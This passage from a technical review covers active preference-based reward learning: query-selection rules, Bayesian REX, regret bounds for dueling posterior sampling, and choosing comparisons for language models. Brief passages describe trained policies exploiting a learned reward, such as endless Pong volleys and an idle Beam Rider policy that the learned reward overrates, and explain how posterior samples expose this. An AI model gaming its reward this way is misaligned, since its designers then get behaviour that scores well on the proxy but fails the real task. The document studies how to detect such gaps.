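Here z is the difference in total predicted reward between the clips. The formula assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison. The models of 2013 to 2016 lacked this lapse rate. It gives every wrong answer a probability of at least 5%, so one mistake lowers the odds of the true reward function by at most a factor of 10 against a reward function that gives every answer a probability of 50%. Four correct answers on clear comparisons are enough to reverse that, whereas the probit model needed 14 after a mistake at a margin of 4.

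A single trained network gives one estimate of the reward and no measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues therefore train three, each on a random sample of the answers drawn with replacement. The networks should agree where the answers determine the reward and may differ elsewhere. The program generates ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and asks about those on which the networks' predictions vary most.

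This is the variance score from the earlier comparison of query rules, with three networks used in place of posterior samples. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation. If a rival explanation of the answers has 10% of the posterior probability, three independent draws will all miss it 73% of the time. The networks also aren't true posterior draws, since they differ only through resampling and the randomness of training.

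In tests with simulated answers (700 per run for the robots and 5,500 for Atari), choosing questions at random did better than the ensemble rule on some tasks. The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When all the questions came at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless volleys.

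With 700 answers, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robotics tasks, and with 1,400 simulated answers it did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may guide the policy better because it also rewards the behaviour that usually leads to success. One reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another noted that the method had no guarantees, and later work provided them using posterior sampling.

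Christiano and colleagues also questioned how much money choosing better questions could save. They estimated that 5,000 Atari answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that computing for one run cost about $25. Halving the number of answers would save less than a third of the total. The case for choosing questions well is stronger when a robot has to learn what one user wants.

### Removing volume

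Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed the Bayesian version for a simulated self-driving car. In this line of work, a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum, w·Φ(ξ), where Φ adds up features such as speed and distance from other cars. The weights w are unknown and have a total length of at most 1. The response model is logistic:

P(ξ_i preferred | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(Φ(ξ_i) − Φ(ξ_j))))

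The logarithm of this expression is concave in w, so with a uniform prior the posterior is log-concave. Unlike the 2012 posterior, it can't have separate peaks that a sampler might miss.

Sadigh and colleagues choose the query that they expect to remove the most volume. Each answer multiplies the belief in every w by the probability that w gave to that answer. If the program doesn't rescale the result, the total belief shrinks, and the amount lost is the volume removed. Let p be the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. That answer leaves a share p of the volume and removes 1 − p, so the expected removal is

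p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Greedy halving maximises this same quantity when answers are error-free. It peaks at 1/2, when the program assigns the two answers equal probability.

Sadigh and colleagues bound the number of iterations their method needs to converge. In simulated driving, it reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively and methods that didn't construct their own trajectories.

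Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, found a serious fault in the volume-removal criterion. If the two clips are identical, every w gives each answer probability 0.5. The question then gets the highest possible score, 1/2, although the answer can't change the belief. Ten such questions would count as removing 99.9% of the volume.

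The fault also undermines the guarantee for greedy selection. According to Bıyık and colleagues, greedy selection removes a volume within a bounded factor of what the best plan removes. But this volume is computed from the unnormalized belief, so the bound is a poor guide to how much is learned. Golovin, Krause and Ray had found the same weakness in greedy halving with noisy answers in 2010.

The printed proof by Bıyık and colleagues mistakenly squares each prediction before averaging over w, while the criterion squares the average. The theorem still holds because identical clips reach the maximum in both versions.

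### A worked case

Suppose a passenger is equally likely to care only about speed, w = (1, 0), or only about keeping away from other cars, w = (0, 1). The program can ask one of three questions. The second column gives the first clip's advantage in speed and in distance.

| First clip compared with second | Feature differences | P(first preferred) if she values speed | P(first preferred) if she values distance | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
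|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Much faster, much closer to other cars | 3, −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Much faster, slightly closer to other cars | 3, −1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Volume removal can't distinguish the useless question from the best one, and it ranks the useless question above the third, which is quite informative.

Information gain is Lindley's measure applied to w. As *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out, it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the program's. Both are 1 bit for identical clips, so the gain is zero. For the much faster, much closer clip, the program's uncertainty is still 1 bit, but the passenger's is 0.28 bits. The measure therefore favours questions that are easy for her to answer, without a separate term for ease. It takes about as much computation as volume removal, because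 both use the same predictions.

Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". In the version that Bıyık and colleagues tested, a person shown identical clips gives that answer 46% of the time, and identical clips no longer get the top score. The extra option improved volume removal considerably, but information gain still learned faster in all four simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each.

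Bıyık and colleagues offer no bound for information gain because it lacks diminishing returns, but they do offer a stopping rule, which the 2012 method lacked. The designer sets a minimum information gain, in bits, for each question, and the program stops when no question is expected to provide its minimum.

This rule accounts only for the value of the next question, so it can stop too early, although they present it as optimal. In the earlier mountain-car case, the rocking policy has a probability of 0.9 and the next question is worth 0.10 bits. If each question carries a penalty of 0.11 bits, the rule stops. But an answer against the rocking policy would raise the value of the next question to 0.24 bits. Asking once, and again only after such an answer, would gain about 0.03 bits on average after subtracting the penalties.

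Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a program using information gain should collect any demonstrations before it asks questions. In three simulated tasks, a program that started from one demonstration learned as much from 10 answers as a program without a demonstration learned from 20 to 35. But on the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three worked less well than one.

### Clips that look realistic

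Information gain can select questions that are easy to answer but compare strange behavior. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) shows one such pair from the driving task. In one clip the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle, and in the other it leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer may reveal how much the person minds collisions compared with leaving the road, but not which of two competent driving styles she prefers.

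Katz and colleagues instead draw reward weights from the posterior and pick the pair that maximises

p(w_i)·p(w_j) + μ·‖w_i − w_j‖

They then show the best trajectory under each. *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced the rule and compared it to Query by Disagreement. The task was to model how air taxis land, with three unknown weights. The rule worked poorly when μ was small, probably because the two policies were too similar. It improved as μ rose to about 500, where the distance term dominates at the start of a run. With simulated answers, the program came close to the true weights after about 40 questions.

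The study also ran a test missing from the 2012 paper, in which the simulated expert answered wrongly at a fixed rate, even on obvious comparisons, while the learner assumed the logistic model. An error rate of 10% made little difference. At 20%, learning was slower but the estimate still came close to the true weights, and at 30% it no longer approached them. Each curve averages only five runs. Katz and colleagues consider the test conservative, since real people err mostly on close comparisons.

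### Questions about weights that don't matter

Katz and colleagues measure the distance between weights, but very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Information gain has the same problem because it counts every bit of information about w equally, as Expected Belief Change does for θ. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that a question is worth asking only if the answer improves the behaviour that the reward function produces.

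Suppose we don't know whether a passenger prefers speed to comfort or whether she minds gravel roads, and each is a fifty-fifty guess. The car will drive only in a city without gravel. She answers a question about speed correctly 80% of the time and one about gravel 95% of the time. The speed question provides 0.28 bits of information and the gravel question 0.71, so a method that maximizes information gain asks about gravel, even though the answer doesn't affect how this car should drive.

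In Ellis and colleagues' method, the designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two reward functions behave. The program chooses the question expected to make two draws from the posterior most similar under f. In the example, suppose f is 1 if both draws imply the same preference between speed and comfort, and 0 otherwise. The expected agreement after the speed question is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. After the gravel question it is still 0.5, so the program chooses the speed question.

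As with Expected Belief Change, Bayes' rule makes it unnecessary to compute a new posterior for every answer. The score for a query Q becomes

Σ_q E[P(q | w)·P(q | w′)·f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

where q runs over the possible answers and w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. One set of samples therefore serves for every candidate question.

Ellis and colleagues tested three choices of f. One checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers, another whether they assign similar rewards after adjusting for differences that can't affect the best policy, and another whether they rank trajectories similarly. They compared the resulting rules with information gain in three settings where the program learned in one domain and used the reward in another:

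- an artificial problem with 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the new domain
- a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, where the program learned on one make of arm and transferred the reward to another
- judgments of writing quality, transferred from a Reddit forum about pets' health to one about philosophy

The new rules beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. The experimenters set the simulated answers to agree with the true reward about 95% of the time, so the results don't show how well the rules work with human answers. In the writing task, the rule that matched predicted answers eventually did best even on the measure that the ranking rule was designed for, so choosing f isn't straightforward. The greedy guarantee applies only if f gives diminishing returns, and Ellis and colleagues don't show that any of their three choices does.

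Their argument partly supports Query by Disagreement, which compares policies by their behavior rather than their parameters. But it compares that behavior only over short clips from the chosen start states, while f can cover the situations in which the system will eventually work.

### When people answered

| Study | People | Answers | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | Contractors, and an author on two tasks | 700 per task | Simulated answers | Half as efficient to equally efficient on most tasks |
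| Bıyık and colleagues, real robot arm | 15 | 15 each, plus one demonstration | Inverse reinforcement learning from five demonstrations | People preferred the system with questions and its results |
| Bıyık and colleagues, simulated driving and tossing | 15 | 30 each, half by each rule | Volume removal | Questions from information gain were easier, and people preferred the final behaviour |
| Bıyık and colleagues, real robot arm | 12 | 30 each, half by each rule | Volume removal | Questions from information gain were easier |
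| Katz and colleagues, simulated driving | 15 | 100 each, plus 75 to test predictions | The same model without a learned feature | Better predictions for 14 people, by 2% to 21% |

None of these studies included a control in which people answered randomly chosen questions, so they don't measure the gain over random selection. Christiano and colleagues ran that comparison only with simulated answers. The closest evidence is still the 2007 study by Brochu and colleagues, where selection roughly halved the number of clicks, but people in that study judged images of materials, not behaviour.

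The studies confirm that the fault in volume removal affects real users. In the driving and tossing tasks, people reported significantly more pairs they couldn't tell apart under volume removal than under information gain. However, the evidence for better final behaviour is limited to each person's rating of one pair of trajectories, with only 15 answers per rule.

In the comparison with demonstrations, the system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several users complained about the wait. Users didn't rate the system as easier to use than giving demonstrations, although many had struggled to steer the arm.

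Katz and colleagues used their realistic-clip rule to produce the questions in their driving study, which tested the reward model more than the questions. They added one feature, computed by a small neural network, to four hand-written ones. Predictions improved for every driver except the one whom the hand-written features already described best. As with the policy features of 2012, a posterior over weights can be narrow and still wrong if the features omit something the person cares about.

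### A posterior for Atari

A posterior over the weights of a deep network is much harder to sample than one over the weights on four driving features. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) made this practical with a method called Bayesian REX (reward extrapolation). It learns from comparisons between existing demonstrations and doesn't need to choose queries.

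The program first trains a network to compress each game screen into 64 numbers, φ(s). Besides the comparisons, it uses training tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting which action led from one screen to the next. It then freezes this network and treats the reward as a weighted sum, w·φ(s). Since w doesn't change from one screen to the next, the total reward of a trajectory is

R(τ) = w·Σ φ(s) = w·Φ(τ)

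The program computes Φ(τ) once for each demonstration and stores it. With 12 demonstrations, testing a new w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications to get the total rewards, plus a little more arithmetic to compare them in the logistic formula. This stage needs no simulator or reinforcement learning.

Brown and colleagues used 66 comparisons, one for each pair of demonstrations, and drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw a single sample for these games, because it has to solve the task for every candidate reward.

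The policy was trained on either the average reward function in the posterior or the most probable one (MAP). The table gives average game scores over 30 attempts.

| Game | Best demonstration | Policy from average reward | Policy from MAP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 |

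The average reward beat the best demonstration in every game. It performed about as well as the MAP reward in two games and better in the other three, by a wide margin in Enduro. This supports averaging over the posterior, which Wilson and colleagues suggested but didn't test. However, the comparisons came from the true game scores, so they contained no human errors.

The sampled reward functions can also reveal a policy that exploits the learned reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing survives until the emulator stops. Its real score was 0, but its average predicted return was 102.5, higher than the 57.6 of the best partly trained policy. In the worst 5% of the samples, however, the do-nothing policy's predicted return was −1,557 or lower, while the partly trained policy's was above 31.5 in 95% of all samples.

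This check was less reliable in Breakout. A policy that never released the ball got a lower bound of 1.0, slightly above the 0.5 for a weak policy that did play. The policy trained on the MAP reward, which scored 401 in the actual game, got a bound of −370. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the posterior contained little evidence about good play. Brown and colleagues then added one attempt by the MAP policy to the top of the ranking and one by the idle policy to the bottom. The bounds changed to 289 and −13.5, respectively.

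Bayesian REX is fast because it treats the 64 features as known. If those features omit something important, the posterior over w won't reflect the resulting uncertainty.

### Rewards compared with policies

A reward function can be reused when the machine or its surroundings change. In the feeding task of Ellis and colleagues, the reward is the negative distance between the spoon and an unknown goal position, so it applies to any arm that can hold a spoon. Policy parameters learned for one arm's joints would generally not work on another.

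The mountain car task shows the difference between learning a reward and learning a policy, even without a change of body. If the engine became strong enough to drive straight up the hill, a learner with the right reward could find the direct route. The rocking policy would still push in whatever direction the car was rolling, and might take it up the left-hand slope first.

Mistakes in a learned reward can also carry over to new settings. When Bıyık and colleagues moved an obstacle closer to their robot arm, the reward learned from demonstrations alone gave so much weight to avoiding it that the arm sometimes didn't reach for the goal. The reward learned from both demonstrations and questions had this problem much less, although they didn't test the difference rigorously.

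Evaluating the response model takes far less computation when the beliefs are about rewards rather than policies. With four features, computing the margins for 50 stored answers takes 200 multiplications, while one gradient in the 2012 example takes 50,000 simulator steps.

Turning the reward into behaviour offsets some of this saving. For every question, the air-taxi program solved two decision processes with 48,000 states each, which took up to 15 seconds. Bayesian REX needs a full reinforcement learning run at the end.

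Learning a reward also makes it easier to do better than the expert. The 2012 learner is designed to match its target policy and can surpass it only by accident. A reward learner can search for behaviour that scores higher than any in its training data, as Bayesian REX did in Atari. It is unclear how much of that gain would remain if people ranked the demonstrations by eye, without the game score.

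## 2019 to 2026: posterior sampling with proven bounds

Wilson and colleagues tested their learner on four tasks but proved nothing about its performance on others. Theorists usually state such guarantees as bounds on regret, the value a learner loses by not following the best policy. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Novoseller, Wei and colleagues proved what they believed was the first regret bound for preference-based reinforcement learning. Like Query by Disagreement, their algorithm draws two policies from its current posterior and asks the expert to compare the resulting trajectories.

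### Two kinds of regret

Suppose the best mountain-car policy has a return of −120, and a program tries policies with returns of −200, −200, −150 and −130. Its cumulative regret, the total shortfall over all attempts, is 80 + 80 + 30 + 10 = 200. If it then settles on a policy with a return of −122, its simple regret, the shortfall of that final choice, is 2. Cumulative regret matters when every poor attempt does harm, for example when a walking aid tries out gaits on a patient. Simple regret is a better measure when the program can practise without doing harm. The 2012 graphs of the MAP policy's return in effect show simple regret.

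A useful bound on cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. The bounds below are Bayesian, meaning they average over the tasks the prior allows. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that an algorithm with such a bound may still learn slowly on some hard tasks.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

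The algorithm extends posterior sampling, a rule that Thompson proposed in 1933. In the usual reinforcement learning version, the program draws one possible world from its posterior, follows the best policy for that world during one attempt, and updates the posterior. A world consists of the transition probabilities and a reward for every combination of state and action. While the posterior is wide, the draws differ widely, so the program tries many policies. As the posterior narrows, the program settles on one good policy.

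Dueling Posterior Sampling replaces the numerical rewards with an expert's comparisons:

1. Draw transition probabilities and rewards from the posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for the drawn world, working backwards from the last step.
3. Repeat both steps with a fresh draw to get a second policy.
4. Run both policies on the real system and ask the expert which trajectory is better.
5. Update the beliefs about transitions and rewards.

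The program observes every transition, so it can update those beliefs by counting. Rewards are harder, because the expert judges a whole trajectory and the program has to work out which steps earned the preference. Novoseller and colleagues do this by linear regression. They code the answer as y = ½ if the expert prefers the first trajectory and −½ otherwise. The list x holds the number of times the first trajectory visited each state–action pair, minus the number for the second. The estimated rewards are

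r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ y·x, with M = λI + Σ x·xᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and λ, which is at least 1, keeps the estimates close to zero while there are few answers. The program draws its rewards from a normal distribution centred on r̂, with a covariance proportional to M⁻¹.

Suppose the mountain car had only two state–action pairs, pushing with the roll and pushing against it. One trajectory has seven pushes with the roll and three against it, the other has three with and seven against, and the expert prefers the first. The difference in counts is x = (4, −4), and with λ = 1 the estimated rewards are 0.06 and −0.06. The response model takes the probability of preferring the first trajectory to be ½ plus the difference in total reward, which gives 98% for this pair. If one trajectory had ten pushes with the roll and the other had ten against it, the model would give an impossible probability of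 171%. A linear response model makes the mathematics tractable, but it works only if the true rewards are small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1.

Both trajectories have the same number of steps, so the entries of x add up to zero. The answers therefore give no information about a constant added to every reward, just as the 2012 answers gave none about some directions of θ. Novoseller and colleagues state that the drawn rewards converge to the true ones, which can't be true for that constant. Their conclusion about policies can still hold, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

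### What the 2019 bound requires

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a utility that adds up over steps, and the linear response model. It also assumes that the noise in the answers is bounded and averages zero, and that the designer knows an upper limit on the size of the rewards. Under these conditions, with a probability that the designer sets, the cumulative Bayesian regret after T steps grows at the rate

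S·√(2·A·T·ln A)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Four times as many steps only double the regret.

Standard proofs for posterior sampling did not apply to preference queries because they rely on the program learning about every trajectory that adds to its regret, whereas a comparison gives information only about the difference between two trajectories. If both policies are bad in the same way, the regret is large but the answer provides no information. Novoseller and colleagues instead used Russo and Van Roy's information ratio, which is the square of a round's regret divided by the information the round provides about the best policy. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, a round with regret r must provide at least r²/Γ of information. The total information can't exceed H, the initial uncertainty about the best policy, so N rounds have a total regret of at most √(Γ·H·N).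 This resembles the counting argument behind query by committee.

The proof first shows that the sampled policies converge to the best one. It then bounds the regret of one policy when the other comes from a fixed distribution, and extends this to a distribution that changes but converges. For known dynamics, Γ is at most SA/2 in every round. For unknown dynamics, that limit holds only eventually, so the guarantee is asymptotic and doesn't bound the regret after any particular number of answers.

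Even if the formula held from the start, it would be very loose. Under the linear model, two trajectories can differ in utility by at most ½, so a pair has a regret of at most 1. For a task with 6 states, 2 actions and 50 steps per trajectory, the bound stays above that trivial limit until about 10,000 answers. For a mountain car with 100 states, 3 actions and 500 steps, it stays above the limit until about 66 million. The theorem shows that the algorithm doesn't get stuck on a poor policy forever, but a designer can't use it to plan how much of an expert's time they'll need.

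The simulations used tasks of about these sizes:

| Task | States | Actions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 2 | a small reward that is easy to find draws the program away from a larger one |
| Random worlds | 10 | 5 | few transitions and rewards to exploit |
| Mountain car | 100 (a 10 × 10 grid) | 3 | the car must back up first, with up to 500 steps per attempt |

A program answered the queries based on each trajectory's hidden total reward, using either the linear model or the logit model at four noise levels. Over 100 runs per setting, Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat an earlier preference-based method. It also came close to ordinary posterior sampling with numerical rewards, although the paper shows this only in graphs. Replacing the linear regression with Gaussian processes often gave the best results, but the regret proof doesn't cover that version. In RiverSwim,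 most versions did better with slightly noisy answers than with nearly perfect ones, because the noise helped the algorithm avoid getting stuck on the small reward.

### Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) seeks a final policy with low simple regret. Its method uses N stored comparisons to turn a vague prior into an informed one, then makes K new preference queries.

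Their response model describes the expert's competence with two parameters, λ and β. The expert has her own estimate of the reward weights, which differs from the true weights by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ (a different λ from the one in the regression). She answers according to the logit model, and β controls how consistently she follows her estimate. The error in her estimate is the same for all her answers, so the model can represent mistakes that share a cause, while the probit, logit and ridge models treat those mistakes as independent.

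In each round, the program draws two worlds from the posterior, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks for a comparison, exactly as in Dueling Posterior Sampling. Agnihotri and colleagues say that top-two Thompson sampling inspired this design. The original top-two rule redraws until the second choice differs from the first, but their version does not. If 90% of the posterior favours one policy and 10% another, the two draws lead to different policies only 18% of the time, so most comparisons are between a policy and itself. At the end, the program computes a policy from the most probable world.

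Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, the simple regret is at most

√( 20·δ₂·S²·A·H³·ln(2KSA/δ₁) / (2K·(1 + ln(SAH/δ₁)) − ln(SAH/δ₁)) )

δ₂ = 2·exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4)

H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and γ limits the chance that the expert prefers the worse of two stored trajectories. If the stored comparisons contributed nothing (δ₂ = 1), the bound would fall roughly as 1/√K. With 6 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and δ₁ = 0.05, it would then take about 25,000 answers to bring the bound below 20, the largest possible regret.

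In the theorem, the stored comparisons make the bound shrink much faster, but this part can't be right as printed. For a one-step task with 1,000 unrelated actions and 100 stored comparisons of randomly chosen actions, answered by a perfect expert, the formula puts the regret below 0.001 with probability 85% after a single new question. But 100 comparisons cover at most 200 actions, so the program has no information about at least 800 of them. A companion result for one-step tasks includes a term for actions that never appear in the data, but the regret bound omits it.

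The proof has two further faults. The step that compares the sampled world with the true one includes the error in the transition probabilities but omits the error in the rewards, which the expert's answers are supposed to reduce. The formula for γ has a sign error that makes an expert with a worse idea of the rewards appear to make fewer mistakes.

### The version that ran

The posterior under the logit model has no closed form, so Agnihotri and colleagues approximated it with a method based on the bootstrap. For each of the two draws, they made new random choices, keeping each new answer with probability 0.75 and each stored answer with probability 0.6, and shifting the prior by a random amount. They then found the most probable world for the altered data. Christiano and colleagues obtained their three reward networks in a similar way.

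The theorem assumes exact posteriors, so it doesn't cover this approximate version. It doesn't quite fit the exact algorithm either, because the proof analyses a policy computed from a random draw, while the algorithm returns one computed from the most probable world. The approximation probably also understates the program's uncertainty. For a simple average of many answers, keeping each answer with probability 0.75 gives draws with only 58% of the correct standard deviation, and lowering the probability to 0.6 raises this to 82%.

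In RiverSwim and the mountain car, the program started from 1,000 stored comparisons and had lower regret than both Dueling Posterior Sampling and an optimistic method by Saha, Pacchiano and Lee. Dueling Posterior Sampling also got the stored comparisons, but the optimistic method did not, so the test against it was uneven. Each curve averages five runs, and the paper gives the regret only in graphs. Regret fell when there were more stored answers or they came from a more competent expert. The program did worse with wrong values for λ or β, though it still beat the other methods.

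The third test treated the 50 steps by which an image generator turns noise into a picture as a trajectory. The program learned its prior from 50,000 human comparisons and then made 100,000 queries for each group of prompts. The answers came from an automatic quality score because no person could answer that many. Sample images from the new method scored higher than those from Dueling Posterior Sampling, and training took 3.7 hours, compared with 3.5. The experiment shows that the approximation can run at this scale, but it didn't test learning from people's answers to the program's own queries.

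### Compared with Query by Disagreement

| | Query by Disagreement | Dueling Posterior Sampling | Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about | policy parameters | transitions and rewards | transitions, rewards and the expert's idea of the rewards |
| A draw gives | a policy | a world, then its best policy | a world, then its best policy |
| Test before asking | distance above a threshold | none | none |
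| Start of the two trajectories | the same hand-chosen state | wherever the task starts | wherever the task starts |
| Needs a simulator | yes | no | no |
| Bound | none | asymptotic, on cumulative regret | on simple regret, with the faults above |

The most important change for the 2019 proof was measuring the expert's answers and the program's performance in the same units. Under the linear model, the expected answer is the difference in utility, so a policy that loses a lot of utility also changes the answers noticeably. The 2012 model lacks this link because its answers depend on distance from a target policy, not on return.

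Measuring regret also removed the committee theorem's condition that queries must provide a minimum amount of information. Under the information ratio, a query can provide no information as long as the policies that generated its trajectories are good.

The rest of the 2019 proof depends on finite tables and linear regression, which restrict it to small problems. Dividing each of the acrobot's four state variables into ten cells gives 10,000 states, and three actions per state make 30,000 unknown rewards. The 2012 policy for the same task had 12 parameters. Novoseller and colleagues name the 2012 method as the closest to theirs and argue that policy search usually needs either more samples or an expert to design the parameters, though their own method needs a designer to choose the grid.

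### Bounds since 2025

Theory for numerical rewards has advanced further. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that plain posterior sampling achieves the best possible leading rate for Bayesian regret in finite tasks under any prior, even one that links rewards to transitions. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves sublinear regret for continuous tasks with unbounded states. Neither result covers learning from an expert's comparisons.

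The preference-based method *UBP2* (2026) gives a policy a bonus for visiting places where the rewards or the dynamics are uncertain, instead of sampling, and bounds the cumulative regret in terms of those uncertainties. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) covers several imperfect experts whose total deviation from the true preferences is limited. Its algorithm compares each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, much like the middle step of the 2019 proof. The upper and lower bounds grow in the same way with the number of episodes, the number of experts and the size of the deviation. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses stored comparisons to build an informed prior for one-step choices, then applies posterior sampling. All three methods model rewards, whereas the 2012 method modelled the policy.

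### Learning the policy directly, without a posterior

Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method for language models, does learn the policy itself from comparisons, with no reward model in between. Its response model is the logit with the margin

z = β·[ log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) ]

where y and y′ are the two responses, π is the policy in training, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and β sets the scale. The expert should tend to prefer the response whose probability has risen more relative to the reference. Contrastive Preference Learning, also from 2023, applies a similar idea to robot control and scores a clip by the log-probabilities that the policy gives its actions.

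In the mountain car example, this model behaves much like the 2012 model. If the policy pushes right 70% of the time and the reference chooses left or right with equal probability, the reference gives every ten-step clip the same probability, so its term drops out. With β = 1, a clip of ten pushes to the right scores higher than one with seven right and three left by 3·ln(0.7/0.3), about 2.5. The expert then prefers the first clip with probability 93%, compared with 99% under the 2012 model. Both models rank the single most probable clip highest, even though the policy rarely produces it.

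The new margin requires no simulation because the program computes the log-probabilities exactly from the stored clips. For 50 answers about ten-step clips, one gradient takes 1,000 policy evaluations, compared with 50,000 simulator steps in the earlier example with 100 rollouts. The designer needs no distance function either. The reference policy replaces the prior over parameters and keeps the learner close to behaviour that is already reasonable.

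Training then produces a single setting of the parameters, which provides no measure of the remaining uncertainty and no principled way to choose the next question. The formula is still compatible with a posterior. For a policy with sixteen parameters, Hybrid Monte Carlo could sample from that posterior with an exact gradient and an exact acceptance test, neither of which the 2012 model allowed. This method is impractical for a network with billions of parameters.

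Agnihotri and colleagues compared their method, which asks questions during learning, with Direct Preference Optimization and a variant of it on RiverSwim and the mountain car. Their method found better policies, but the other two learned only from stored comparisons, so the result is stronger evidence for asking questions during learning than for using a posterior.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

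A language model can generate many responses to a prompt, so someone must choose which pairs to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) trains an ensemble of small reward networks on top of a shared frozen network and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models generate candidate responses, a rule picks two of the responses, and a large language model judges them.

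One rule, double Thompson sampling, draws two reward functions from the ensemble and picks the best response under each. It is the one-step counterpart of Dueling Posterior Sampling. A reversed version picks the best response under one draw and the worst under another to get a large gap in quality. The reversed rule, and another that picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, consistently beat the standard one. This makes sense because the standard rule limits regret by avoiding poor responses, which matters when users receive them. In a training set, a poor response harms nobody and may provide a clearer contrast. Melikidze and colleagues report that their best datasets matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labels.

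Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want to predict the preferred response in every pair, so they ask about pairs whose margin could still be positive or negative. If one pair's margin lies between 0.5 and 2.5 and another's between −0.2 and 0.4, they ask about the second, although the first is more uncertain. They prove a bound on the number of labels that depends on how close the pairs are, and show that its main term is near the best possible under the logit model. Establishing the sign of a margin of 1 with 95% confidence takes about 14 independent answers to the same question, and a margin of 0.1 takes about 1,500. Answers about other pairs help, because the pairs share features, but getting a near-tie right hardly improves the responses that a user sees.

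In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from selection. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by Direct Preference Optimization, generating new responses during training. Their selection rule picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest estimated difference in quality. Compared with random pairs, the rule did not meaningfully increase how often a judge preferred the trained model to its starting point, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

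The rule did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained for harmlessness. With one of the judges, training on random pairs lowered the model's average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed. Training on selected pairs left its accuracy unchanged.

These results cover only one rule, and the second half of that rule doesn't select for uncertainty, since a large estimated difference means the model already predicts a particular answer. According to *CoAct* (2026), the same 2024 work has a rule that picks the pairs the model is least sure about. The studies also drew their responses from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues chose among the outputs of 30 models of very different quality, so a random pair could easily be a poor one. Oh and colleagues chose among samples from a single model, and suggest that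 such samples are already informative enough for random choice to work.
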